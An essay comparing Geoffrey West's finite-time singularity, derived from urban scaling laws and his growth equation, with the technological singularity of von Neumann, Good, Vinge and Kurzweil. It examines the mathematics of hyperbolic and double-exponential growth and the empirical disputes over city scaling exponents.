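# Geoffrey West's finite-time singularity and the technological singularity of von Neumann, Vinge and Kurzweil

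## What von Neumann, Vinge and Kurzweil meant by a singularity

Geoffrey West, a theoretical physicist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that growth driven by human interaction follows an equation whose solution becomes infinite at a finite date, and that societies must innovate ever faster to postpone that date, or collapse. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil use "singularity" to mean a coming transformation of human life by machine or machine-enhanced intelligence, usually called the technological singularity. All three took the word from mathematics, West in its technical sense and Vinge and Kurzweil as a metaphor. Vinge and Kurzweil trace their use of it to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957.

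### Exponential growth and finite-time singularities

A quantity x that grows in proportion to its own size obeys, in suitable units, the equation dx/dt = x, where dx/dt is the speed at which x grows. If x starts at 1, the solution is the exponential x = eᵗ. It becomes enormous but is finite at every date. It always takes 0.69 units of time to double, whether from 1 to 2 or from one billion to two billion.

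If the speed of growth instead equals the square of x, so that dx/dt = x², the solution is x = 1/(t_c − t), where t_c is the critical time. If x starts at 1, t_c is 1. x reaches 2 halfway to t_c, 4 at three quarters of the way and 8 at seven eighths. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so an infinite number of doublings fits into one unit of time, and at t_c the formula divides by zero. Past t_c it gives negative values, which have no meaning for the size of a population or an economy.

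A power lower than 2 also produces a singularity, as long as it is above 1. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote the power as (n+1)/n and obtained the solution x = (n/(n − t))ⁿ, which diverges at t = n. A power of 2 gives a singularity at t = 1, a power of 1.1 gives one at t = 10, and a power of 1.01 gives one at t = 100. The singularity comes later as the power falls towards 1, and at exactly 1 the growth is an ordinary exponential with no singularity.

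A third kind of growth, which matters for Kurzweil, lies between these two. If dx/dt = x(1 + ln x), where ln is the natural logarithm, the solution is a double exponential, in which the percentage growth rate grows exponentially. This growth is faster than exponential and its doubling times shorten, but Moravec notes that it has no singularity. The table compares the three kinds, each starting from x = 1.

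| | dx/dt = x | dx/dt = x(1 + ln x) | dx/dt = x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution | eᵗ | exp(eᵗ − 1) | 1/(1 − t) |
| Time for 1st doubling | 0.693 | 0.527 | 0.500 |
| Time for 2nd doubling | 0.693 | 0.343 | 0.250 |
| Time for 3rd doubling | 0.693 | 0.255 | 0.125 |
| Time for 10th doubling | 0.693 | 0.091 | 0.001 |
| Becomes infinite | never | never | at t = 1 |

In the middle column, the hundredth doubling takes about a hundredth of a time unit and the thousandth about a thousandth. The sum of these times grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings still take infinite time. A curve with shortening doubling times therefore heads for a singularity only if those times shorten fast enough to have a finite sum.

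### Von Neumann's remark

Von Neumann's remark about a singularity survives in one sentence of *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

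Ulam describes the conversation in a single sentence and gives no date for it. He names no cause for the acceleration beyond technology itself, and he does not mention machine intelligence, although other pages of the obituary deal with von Neumann's work on computers and automata. The wording may be partly Ulam's, because the sentence has no quotation marks, whereas the one just before it quotes von Neumann directly on the possibility that humanity might lose its curiosity about science. Ulam was also working against a deadline. In a letter of 30 December 1957, now in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Ulam Obituary* file, he told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that the first draft was "written in haste" and still open to changes.

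*Singularity as Phase Transition* (2011), a blog post on the subject, suggests that von Neumann may have meant a finite-time singularity, but concedes that anyone can only guess. The word "accelerating" doesn't settle the question, because it fits every column of the table. "Essential singularity" has an exact meaning in complex analysis, but applying it here reads too much into the phrase. A page later Ulam writes that knowledge of history shaped von Neumann's forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", another term from complex analysis, which he is plainly using as a figure of speech. In the strict sense, an essential singularity is a point near which a function's values come arbitrarily close to every number. The hyperbola 1/(t_c − t) has a milder kind, so on that reading the phrase would not describe West's sort of curve.

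### Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's essay

The link to machine intelligence came from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good held that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He thought it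 more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but no one did.

Those steps don't determine how fast the explosion goes. If every generation of machines took a year to design the next and doubled its abilities, growth would only be exponential. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical treatment of the question, finds that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the time taken by each round of improvement rapidly approaches zero. It also finds that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. An intelligence explosion could therefore be real and very fast without being a finite-time singularity.

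Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, built on Good and quoted the argument at length. Vinge saw several routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks might do so together with their users;
- the link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counted as superhuman;
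- biology might improve the human brain itself.

All the routes except the biological one depend on computer hardware, and Vinge inferred from the steady improvement of hardware that the event would come within thirty years. To avoid the vagueness of earlier enthusiasts, he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the human-machine route, which he called intelligence amplification, was probably easier than pure artificial intelligence, because it starts with minds that already work and doesn't require anyone to understand and build one from scratch.

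Vinge uses an analogy with evolution to explain why this event would break with the past more than printing or electricity did. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection can work, and each change has to be tested in the world. Humans can simulate the test in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster would differ from us as we differ from other animals, and they could create still more intelligent successors even faster. Vinge calls this the Singularity because it is the moment when "our old models must be discarded", since the world no longer works as they assume. He reports that science-fiction writers had already met it as an opaque wall across the future, because they could no longer extrapolate far without reaching something they could not imagine.

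Vinge's singularity is a limit on prediction caused by superhuman intelligence. He comments that von Neumann, in Ulam's sentence, seems to have been thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect, which Vinge considers the essence of the singularity. Without superhuman intellect, Vinge writes, "we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". On this reading, von Neumann, the supposed founder of the idea, had a different idea that is closer in subject to West's, since West also writes about ordinary human innovation.

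Vinge's essay also describes how the singularity might fail to happen. At a 1992 workshop on machine thought, most participants accepted an estimate that hardware as powerful as the brain was ten to forty years away. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, which could leave those computers short by a factor of ten billion. If so, Vinge wrote, hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and there would be no runaway. He expected the result to be a golden age, but also an end of progress.

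Some readers have nonetheless credited Vinge with a finite-time singularity. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, an online encyclopedia, Vinge held that the doubling period of scientific knowledge would fall to zero, so that an infinite amount of knowledge would appear in a finite time. In the 1993 essay, Vinge wrote only of an "exponential runaway". Vinge (2005) explained in a conference talk that the word "singularity" is an analogy with mathematics, where it means a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite", and with physics, where it means a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is harder to know. Vinge knew of work on finite-time singularities, since the talk's reference list includes a 2001 paper by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette on such singularities in world population and economic indices, with a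 note that it came upon strangeness in the near future "from a very different direction".

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that any evolutionary process, biological or technological, uses the methods produced at one stage to create the next, and that its rate of progress therefore grows exponentially. Each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as it exhausts its potential. A new approach takes over before improvement stops. Kurzweil counted Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the fifth such approach in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

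In a second loop, people spend more on improving computing as it gets cheaper, which raises the growth rate itself. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century by speed per thousand dollars and found the doubling time falling from three years (1910 to 1950) to two (1950 to 1966) and then to about one. His later book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), adds fifteen lists of milestones in biology and technology, which the Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev later re-analysed. In Kurzweil's own chart, the gap between milestones shrinks from two billion years (from the origin of life to cells) to fourteen years (from the personal computer to the World Wide Web).

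The appendix to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited", gives the mathematics. It assumes that computing power is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that W grows at a rate proportional to computing power. dW/dt is then proportional to W, so W grows exponentially. If the money spent on computing also grows exponentially, W grows as a double exponential, but neither curve reaches infinity in a finite time.

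Kurzweil points out in the appendix that any growth law of the form dW/dt = Wᵃ, with a above 1, has a singularity at a finite date, and that "even the modest" W² is enough. He rejects this case because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite, and because the data to date match a double exponential. He then derives the double exponential a second way, from the value of networks. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed that the value of a network of n users is proportional to n². Kurzweil thinks this is too high, because if the Internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises but does not double. He puts the total value at n × log(n). With that term, the growth equation becomes the one in the middle column of the table. Metcalfe's n² would have produced a finite-time singularity instead, so the choice between the two curves depends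 on how much people gain from being connected to more people.

The first of those reasons does little to favour a double exponential over a hyperbola. Finite resources would prevent either curve from continuing forever, and a hyperbola could still describe growth well until resources began to limit it. The doubling times in the data, of three years, two years and one year, fit a double exponential about as well as they fit a hyperbola, which requires doubling times to fall steadily towards zero.

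Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He explains the mathematical sense of the word with the function 1/x, which exceeds any limit as x approaches zero, but says that his own growth rates "remain finite, although extraordinarily large". In his view, there is a break only from the standpoint of people who have not been enhanced. In the book's *Epilogue* (2005), he puts the capacity of the universe to support intelligence at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second, which is vast but finite. He allows that intelligence could exceed every finite level only if a future civilization could spread into other universes.

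Kurzweil prefers an analogy with black holes. The *Epilogue* argues that quantum mechanics does not allow truly infinite density inside a black hole, yet physicists still use the word "singularity", and their interest is in the event horizon, the boundary past which an outside observer cannot easily see. Kurzweil likens that observer to a brain capable of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ calculations per second trying to understand a civilization of 2099 capable of 10⁶⁰. When the writer Kevin Kelly criticized the book's use of exponential growth, Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, repeated that the metaphor refers to the event horizon and not to a point of infinity. He also holds that seeing past it is difficult but not impossible, just as physicists can reason about the inside of a black hole, whereas Vinge considers the future beyond the singularity harder to see.

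In the questions and answers that accompany *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil chose 2045 because the nonbiological intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. A different multiple would give a different year. Exponentials and double exponentials have no special date like the t_c of a hyperbola. Even the "knee of the curve", where Kurzweil says an exponential trend turns explosive, moves when someone redraws the graph on another scale.

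Kurzweil also gives humans a larger part than Vinge does. He expects that by 2029 computers will pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a person in conversation. After that, he expects machines to improve their own designs in a cycle that unaided people cannot follow, much as in Good's argument. But he also expects tiny robots in the brain's capillaries to connect people's neurons to computers. The nonbiological part of human thinking will then keep growing while the biological part stays fixed, until there is no distinction between human and machine. Kurzweil insists that the resulting civilization will still be human.

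In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps the dates of 2029 and 2045 and still expects humans to merge with machines. He now predicts that people will link the upper layers of the brain's cortex to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and that this will expand human intelligence millions of times by 2045. He also says more bluntly than before that "singularity" is a metaphor and that "exponential growth does not imply infinity".

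Kurzweil has changed his estimate of how fast computing improves more than he has changed his dates. In 2005 he wrote that price-performance was doubling about every year and that the doubling time was still falling. In his 2024 book he gives a doubling time of about sixteen months. He also says that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing power as when the earlier book came out, which is the same pace over some eighteen years. He describes the long-run trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means exponential growth with a constant doubling time. On this measure at least, the second level of exponential growth has not continued, and that was the part of Kurzweil's law closest to West's kind of curve.

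## West's growth equation and its infinite point

West's singularity comes out of data on cities. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, a paper West co-wrote, gathered figures for hundreds of cities in the United States, Europe and China and fitted each quantity to a scaling law:

Y = Y₀Nᵝ

N is a city's population, Y is the city's total of something such as wages or patents, Y₀ is a constant that sets the general level, and β is the scaling exponent. If β is 1, Y is proportional to population. If β is above 1, larger cities have more Y per person, and if it is below 1, they have less. The table gives some measured exponents. The last column is calculated from them, because doubling the population multiplies the amount per person by 2ᵝ⁻¹.

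| Quantity | Cities | β | Change per person when population doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | 331, US | 1.27 | +21% |
| New AIDS cases | 93, US | 1.23 | +17% |
| Serious crimes | 287, US | 1.16 | +12% |
| Total wages | 361, US | 1.12 | +9% |
| Household water use | 295, China | 1.01 | +1% |
| Road surface | 29, Germany | 0.83 | −11% |
| Petrol stations | 318, US | 0.77 | −15% |

Infrastructure has exponents of around 0.8, because larger cities share it more efficiently. Individual needs, such as water and housing, have exponents close to 1. Wages, inventions, crime and disease depend on contact between people, and their exponents are mostly between 1.1 and 1.3. Some estimates are rough. The exponent for economic output across 196 European cities is 1.26, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.09 to 1.46.

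### From scaling to growth

To get from these comparisons to a theory of growth, Bettencourt and colleagues assume that a city spends its resources Y on two things. Maintaining one person costs R per unit of time, and adding one person to the population costs E. This gives Y = RN + E(dN/dt). Putting in the scaling law and rearranging produces the growth equation:

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)Nᵝ − (R/E)N

The first term is output and the second is maintenance. What happens to the city depends on β:

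- If β is below 1, maintenance eventually catches up with output and the population levels off at (Y₀/R)^(1/(1 − β)). The same equation describes animals, which stop growing for this reason.
- If β is exactly 1, the population grows exponentially at the rate (Y₀ − R)/E.
- If β is above 1 and the city starts with a surplus, output pulls further and further ahead of maintenance, and the population becomes infinite at a finite date.

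The substitution u = N¹⁻ᵝ turns the growth equation into a simple linear one. When β is above 1, N becomes infinite at the moment u reaches zero, which happens at

t_c = −[E/((β − 1)R)] × ln[1 − (R/Y₀)N(0)¹⁻ᵝ]

where N(0) is the starting population. The quantity (R/Y₀)N(0)¹⁻ᵝ is the share of its resources that the city spends on maintenance at the start. The logarithm exists only if that share is below 1, so the condition for growth is that the city produces more than it needs to maintain itself, or N(0) > (R/Y₀)^(1/(β − 1)). The paper prints this inequality the other way round, apparently by mistake, since a city below the threshold shrinks. If the maintenance share is small, t_c is approximately E/((β − 1)Y₀) × N(0)¹⁻ᵝ. The printed approximation has R where this one has Y₀, which looks like another slip. Neither affects the main result, that a larger starting population brings the singularity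 closer.

Suppose that β is 1.15, that a city initially spends half its resources on maintenance, and that E/R is 20 years. The 20 years is the paper's own estimate of E/R, which it interprets as the time an average person takes to become productive. Then t_c = −(20/0.15) × ln(0.5), or about 92 years. A city that starts with twice the population but has the same Y₀, R and E initially spends only 45% of its resources on maintenance, and its t_c is about 80 years. The difference, about twelve years, is the time the first city takes to double its population.

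The equation's predictions become implausible long before t_c. The first city in this example grows by 5% a year at the start, and after 80 years it is about 100,000 times its original size. If it began with a million people, it would then have 100 billion, more than ten times the world's population.

The date also depends heavily on the maintenance share, which is an assumed value in the example. t_c falls to 38 years if the share is a quarter and rises to 307 if it is nine tenths. Bettencourt and colleagues put t_c for a city of a million people at about 50 years. Their printed approximation gives that figure if β is about 1.1, but only by treating R and Y₀ as equal, which amounts to assuming that such a city spends a quarter of its resources on maintenance.

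### Innovation cycles

No city reaches the singularity, because resources run short first. In the equation, scarcity lowers Y₀, which raises the share of resources used for maintenance. Once maintenance takes more than the city produces, the population starts to fall. Bettencourt and colleagues describe the outcome as stagnation and then collapse.

They argue that a city can avoid this through a major innovation that changes the parameters and starts a new cycle of growth from the current population. West's examples include iron, coal and digital technology. Each new cycle has a later singularity than the one it replaces. But each cycle starts with a larger population, which makes t_c shorter, so innovations have to come at shorter and shorter intervals. The paper calls this an "accelerating treadmill".

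As evidence, Bettencourt and colleagues plot the growth rate of New York City's population over time. They find successively shorter periods of faster-than-exponential growth, separated by brief slowdowns. They compare t_c for each period with the population at its start, and report that their formula fits well with β = 1.09. They also cite Kurzweil for similar acceleration in technology. The New York result is suggestive but weak evidence, since it concerns one city and the exponent appears to have been fitted to the same periods that the formula is supposed to explain.

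Even an infinite series of innovation cycles would take a finite time. Suppose that every cycle multiplies the population by ten while Y₀, R, E and β stay the same. If β is 1.15, each cycle is about 0.71 times as long as the one before, because 10 to the power −0.15 is about 0.71. The lengths add up as 1 + 0.71 + 0.50 + 0.35 and so on, for a total of about 3.4 times the first cycle. If the first cycle lasted 50 years, an infinite number of innovations would have to fit into about 170 years.

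If the parameters stay fixed, resets do not delay the singularity. The equation depends only on the current population and the parameters, so a city that "restarts" at ten million people with the old parameters continues along the old curve, and its cycles add up to the original t_c. An innovation can move the date only by changing the parameters. A single change can postpone the singularity, but the cycles after it will again shrink and add up to a finite total.

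The approximation for t_c implies that the singularity comes later only if E rises or if Y₀ or β falls, and each of these changes slows the city's growth. An innovation that only raised output per person would bring the singularity closer, although it would also protect the city against scarcity. To keep every cycle the same length, the ratio E/Y₀ would have to rise by about 41% each time the population grew tenfold.

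### Disputes over the exponents

All of this requires β to stay above 1 however large the city becomes. Shalizi (2011), in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies*, tested the claim on the economic output of 366 US metropolitan areas. A power law with an exponent of 1.12 accounts for 96% of the variation in total output, but mostly because more people produce more. Shalizi calculated that population would still account for 94% if output per person were unrelated to city size. The power law accounts for only 24% of the variation in output per person.

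Other curves fit about as well. A logarithmic curve accounts for 23% of the variation in output per person, and a logistic curve, which levels off in the largest cities, for 26%. In the growth equation, if output per person rises with the logarithm of population, the population grows as a double exponential, which never becomes infinite. If output per person levels off, growth settles down to an ordinary exponential. The data don't distinguish between the three curves, so they can't show that there is a singularity. Kurzweil made the same kind of choice between n² and n × log(n) for the value of a network.

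Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn (2013), in *The hypothesis of urban scaling*, replied that a power law with an exponent near 1 must look much like a logarithm over the limited range of sizes that real cities cover. They argue that a good logarithmic fit does not rule out the power law, which they prefer because it follows from the assumption that cities work the same way at every size. This is a reasonable defence of the power law as a description of existing cities. It gives much less support to the singularity, which depends on the curve's behaviour far beyond the size of any existing city, where the two functions diverge.

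Shalizi offered another explanation for the wealth of large cities. In the 133 cities with complete data, the effect of population on output per person vanished once he took account of how much each city relied on finance, information technology, professional services and company management. Specialists in these fields need many customers, so they settle in large cities. Size may still matter, since it may be what attracts the specialists. But a country's specialists can't all gather in every city, so growth in all cities at once might not raise output per person as the scaling law implies.

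The exponents also depend on where researchers draw a city's boundaries. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013) defined cities in England and Wales in more than 20,000 ways, using different thresholds for population density and commuting. Total income was proportional to population under all of them, which means a β of about 1 and no singularity. Patents scaled superlinearly across all cities of more than 10,000 people, but when the sample included only those above 50,000, the data were compatible with an exponent of 1. Some of the most inventive places for their size, such as Cambridge, were far from the largest.

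Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn show mathematically that wrongly splitting or merging cities can push an exponent towards 1 and hide a real effect. Such errors may explain some of the English results, but Arcaute and colleagues found the same pattern for income when they defined metropolitan areas by commuting, much as the 2007 paper did. They suspect that London's dominance makes the country unusual. In *Analyzing urban scaling laws in the United States over 115 years* (2024), Burghardt, Uhl and colleagues report a better match with theory for the infrastructure of 857 metropolitan areas between 1900 and 2015, though with regional differences. The singularity depends instead on the superlinear scaling of output.

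### The cost of maintenance

The growth equation also assumes that maintaining a person costs the same in a city of any size, but the 2007 paper reports that housing costs scale superlinearly, roughly in line with wealth. If all maintenance rose exactly in line with output, the singularity would still occur, but in the worked example it would come after 133 years instead of 92. If maintenance rose faster than output, growth would stop.

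Sarkar (2026), in *Superlinear cities, finite limits*, analyses cities whose benefits and costs both scale superlinearly. If the exponent for costs is slightly higher than the exponent for benefits, costs overtake benefits at a finite population, even though benefits keep accelerating. In 102 Australian urban areas, average rent per renting household and average commuting distance rose more steeply with city size than average pay. The comparison of total rent with total income was statistically inconclusive, and rent is also income for landlords, so these figures don't fully measure a city's maintenance costs. But they do concern maintenance costs, which West's growth equation holds constant per person. If the equation used costs like Sarkar's instead, the population would level off.

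### From many cities to one growing city

Even a reliable exponent would only describe how cities of different sizes compare at one time. The growth equation applies it to a single city as it grows, which assumes that a town of 100,000 people will resemble today's cities of a million once it reaches that size. Depersin and Barthelemy (2017), in *From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities*, point out that central Paris in 1840 and Phoenix, Arizona, in 1990 each had about a million inhabitants. Few people would expect the two cities to develop alike after reaching that size.

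Depersin and Barthelemy tested the assumption on traffic delays in 101 US cities from 1982 to 2014. Pooling all cities and years gave an exponent of 1.36. Only about 30% of the cities individually followed a single power law, with an average exponent of 2.46. In another 40%, the growth in delays changed abruptly, typically from very steep to much gentler. In some cities, including Akron, Ohio, the delay per commuter stopped rising.

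Bettencourt, Yang and colleagues answered in *The interpretation of urban scaling analysis in time* (2020) that an exponent measured over time mixes the effect of size with changes that would have happened anyway. In a simplified case, the exponent for a single city equals the cross-city exponent plus η/γ, where η is the rate at which Y₀ rises everywhere and γ is the growth rate of the city's population. If wages rise by 3% a year across the country and a city's population grows by 1% a year, a true exponent of 1.12 will appear as 4.12. If the population is hardly growing, the measured exponent can take almost any value.

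This accounts for at least part of what Marquis and Barthelemy (2026) found in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, a study of total wages in 363 US metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2015. Across cities the exponent stayed close to 1.13, but within cities over time it averaged between 4 and 5, about what the formula gives when wages are rising generally. They still reject the 2020 reply, because they regard the histories of individual cities as fundamental and the cross-city exponent as a statistical by-product. Their clearest example is land area. Individual cities spread roughly in proportion to their populations, sometimes with a change of slope, but comparing 19 such cities on a single date gives an exponent of only 0.5 to 0.7, which does not describe how any of them grew.

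The best support for superlinear growth within cities comes from Sweden. Keuschnigg (2019), in *Scaling trajectories of cities*, followed the wages of 1.12 million men in 73 labour markets from 1990 to 2012. Before adjustment, total wages rose with the size of a city's male workforce to the power 1.82. After Keuschnigg removed the effects of national economic growth, education, work experience and migration, the exponent was 1.09, which is still above 1 and higher than the 1.04 he found by comparing cities in 2012. In the worked example, an exponent of 1.09 gives a singularity after about 147 years and 1.04 gives one after about 355, so a small difference in β moves the date by about two centuries.

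The 2020 reply defends the scaling exponent but raises a problem for the growth equation. In Marshall (2020), *'Rosetta stone' for urban scaling makes sense of how cities change*, a news release from the Santa Fe Institute, Bettencourt says that time and population size "need to be treated separately because they express different phenomena". The 2007 growth equation does not separate them. It keeps Y₀ constant within each cycle, so every gain in output per person comes from population growth. If Y₀ also rises for other reasons, such as technology invented elsewhere, population alone no longer determines t_c. Lobo, Bettencourt and Ortman (2025), in *Urban scaling theory*, attribute part of the wider dispute to misunderstandings about the nature and purpose of the research, but this difficulty comes from the theory's own equations.

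The equation also predicts that the populations of larger cities grow by a higher percentage each year. In the worked example, a city of a million people grows by 5% a year, and a city of ten million with the same parameters should grow by 9%. Verbavatz and Barthelemy (2020), in *The growth equation of cities*, derived a different equation from migration records in the United States, France, Britain and Canada. In their equation, the average growth rate does not depend on a city's size, and rare, large waves of migration between cities dominate the outcome. Simulations with this equation reproduce the sudden rises and falls of French cities since 1876 much better than the standard model of random growth. The migration records cover only about five years in each country, which is too short to rule out a slow acceleration. A defender of West's equation could also reply that large and small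 cities are in different innovation cycles with different parameters, but the equation would then no longer predict which of them should grow faster.

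## What West says about the technological singularity and machine intelligence

West uses much of the vocabulary of the technological singularity but not its central idea. He quotes von Neumann's remark, and by 2024 he was using the term "technological singularity" in his own lectures, but he means the point at which his growth equation goes to infinity. He has extended that equation from cities to all human activity, and he still attributes the growth to contact between people. He has named computers and the internet as innovations that began new cycles, but he has said little about AI.

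### From Kurzweil's data to von Neumann's remark

The earliest link between West's work and the technological singularity is in the 2007 paper, which cites Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Bettencourt, West and their colleagues took data from Kurzweil but not his theory, because they explain the acceleration of technology by the growth of cities.

*Scale* (2017), West's book for general readers, extended the argument from cities to civilization. According to a blogger's chapter notes, *Let's Read Scale (Geoffrey West, 2017)* (2020), West expects faster-than-exponential growth to bring civilization to an "essential singularity" within about a century. Because nothing physical can become infinite, he expects exhaustion and collapse to come first. To prevent this, he wants a "grand unified theory of sustainability" that would guide people towards a steadier way of living. The blogger points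 out that West's earlier evidence concerns cities, but personally finds the extension to civilization credible because of the data in Kurzweil's book. The notes include no candidate for the next innovation.

The blogger also thinks that "essential singularity" is a mistake, because West's equation gives only an ordinary power of 1/(t_c − t), roughly the 6.7th if β is 1.15. This is right for a single cycle, but West applies the term to a series of cycles, each with its own t_c, whose dates get closer and closer together as they approach a final one. Mathematicians often call a point where infinitely many singularities accumulate an essential singularity. The population would still grow as the 6.7th power of one over the time remaining until the final date, if each cycle multiplies it by the same factor and the parameters stay fixed.

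When the book was new, West discussed it with the radio interviewer Mary-Charlotte Domandi. He counted farming, iron, coal, printing and computers among the innovations that reset the clock, and said that the internet and information technology had felt almost like starting over. In his view, such innovations only postpone collapse. He said the time available for each one had shrunk from a century or two to fifteen or twenty years, and would have to shrink to ten and then five.

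West doubts that this can go on, partly for biological reasons. He told Domandi that people still need about eight hours of sleep and that their brains are not significantly different from those of 100,000 years ago. He therefore feared a "socio-economic heart attack". Kurzweil expects technology to remove this biological limit by joining brains to computers. West did not discuss this possibility in the interview, although it bears directly on his argument.

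By 2018 West was quoting von Neumann. His slides for a Santa Fe Institute summer school, *Searching for Simplicity and Unity in the Complexity of Life* (West 2018), put the remark together with the words "THE SINGULARITY IS NEAR!", the title of Kurzweil's book with an exclamation mark added. The slide shortens the sentence and presents it as von Neumann's own, though it is Ulam's paraphrase. The full version, which Vinge quoted, also mentions "changes in the mode of human life". West left out that phrase, although it is closer to his own subject than the words about technology are.

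Another slide charts how long new products took to reach ten million customers in the United States. The telephone took more than 40 years, cable television 25, the fax machine 20, the mobile phone 11, the video recorder 8, the personal computer 6 and the internet 3. The chart carries the name of Damien Broderick, a science-fiction writer who wrote an early book on the technological singularity, so West was again taking data from writing on the singularity.

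The chart exaggerates the acceleration. Ten million customers were about a tenth of the American population around 1915, when the telephone was reaching that mark, but only about 4% in the mid-1990s. The chart also lists the products in order of adoption time. The trend would be less smooth in order of launch, because mobile phones went on sale in 1983, after video recorders and personal computers, but took longer than either to reach ten million customers. Finally, the chart shows adoption times, whereas West's theory predicts that the intervals between major innovations will shrink.

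### The 2024 lecture

The physicist Sean Carroll (2024) devoted a podcast episode to a lecture that West had just given at Johns Hopkins University. According to Carroll, West used the term "technological singularity", went through its history and urged the audience to take the idea seriously. West observed that von Neumann never elaborated on his remark, although he usually wrote his ideas down. West suggested that his own work could in a sense fill in the missing mathematics.

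West's equation gives von Neumann's remark a precise form, but Ulam's sentence reporting it is too vague to show that von Neumann had such a curve in mind. West also supplies a cause, human interaction, that isn't in Ulam's sentence.

Carroll had never worried much about the singularity of Vinge and Kurzweil, but he found West's version more persuasive for two reasons. First, West showed how fast people adopt new technologies, which is easier to measure than the technological breakthroughs Kurzweil counted. Carroll doubts that anyone can count breakthroughs objectively, since it is unclear whether, for example, every new iPhone is an innovation. As an example of fast adoption, he cites the record speed at which people took up ChatGPT, but he does not make clear whether West used it too. Second, West said little about AI, so his argument did not depend on any view of what AI is or might do.

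Carroll goes too far when he concludes that the underlying cause is "almost irrelevant" because the data themselves point to something like a singularity. Later in the episode, he himself warns that it is very hard to tell from limited, noisy data whether a curve is exponential or heading for a singularity. He also reports West's view that nobody can safely extrapolate such curves without a theory of what drives them. The case for a singularity therefore still depends on superlinear scaling, so the disputes about cities apply to it too.

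### The anthroposphere and its phase transition

West now applies the theory to what he calls the anthroposphere, all human social and economic activity on the planet. Carroll reports that much of the 2024 lecture drew on work by the climate scientist Will Steffen, who described a "Great Acceleration" in many quantities at once. Steffen's graphs follow social, economic and environmental trends from 1750 to 2010, and most of them rise ever more steeply.

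West returned to the subject in a London lecture on 18 March 2025. The announcement, LSE's *Growth, innovation and singularities* (2025), asks whether the anthroposphere can sustain its faster-than-exponential growth or is on the edge of a major transition. It lists "impending singularities and tipping points" among the consequences of his scaling laws. The abstract of his 2026 lecture in Copenhagen, in the Niels Bohr Institute's *Niels Bohr Lecture by Geoffrey West, Santa Fe Institute*, is more definite. According to the abstract, the theory predicts the observed growth, and this growth leads to a finite-time singularity, which signals "a second-order phase transition" that could result in depopulation and collapse.

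The global model is harder to test than the urban one because researchers can estimate β for cities by comparing hundreds of them on the same date, but there is only one anthroposphere. If West estimates a global exponent from curves like Steffen's, he has to separate the effect of size from general progress, a problem that Bettencourt, his co-author in 2007, described for single cities. Reproducing past growth is also weaker evidence than a successful forecast. Carroll said in March 2024 that West had not yet published a lot of the theory behind the lecture, and neither the London announcement nor the Copenhagen abstract gives an exponent or a date. Carroll guesses that, if the numbers are right, a major shift will come within 50 to 100 years.

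A phase transition is a change in the state of a substance, such as melting or boiling. At ordinary pressure, propane boils at about −42 °C. As the liquid turns to gas, it absorbs heat while its temperature stays constant, and its density drops abruptly. Physicists call a transition with such a jump first-order. A second-order transition has no such jump. Propane has one at its critical point, at about 97 °C and 42 atmospheres, where the liquid and the gas become a single fluid. As propane approaches that point, its heat capacity, the heat needed to warm it by one degree, rises towards infinity.

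In the 2024 lecture, West showed a graph of propane's heat capacity that resembles the solution of his growth equation, with temperature in place of time. It shows that a quantity in an ordinary physical system can rise toward infinity without the system ceasing to exist. Carroll adds that no one measures an infinite value, because real systems smooth out the peak. Past the transition, the substance settles into a different equilibrium.

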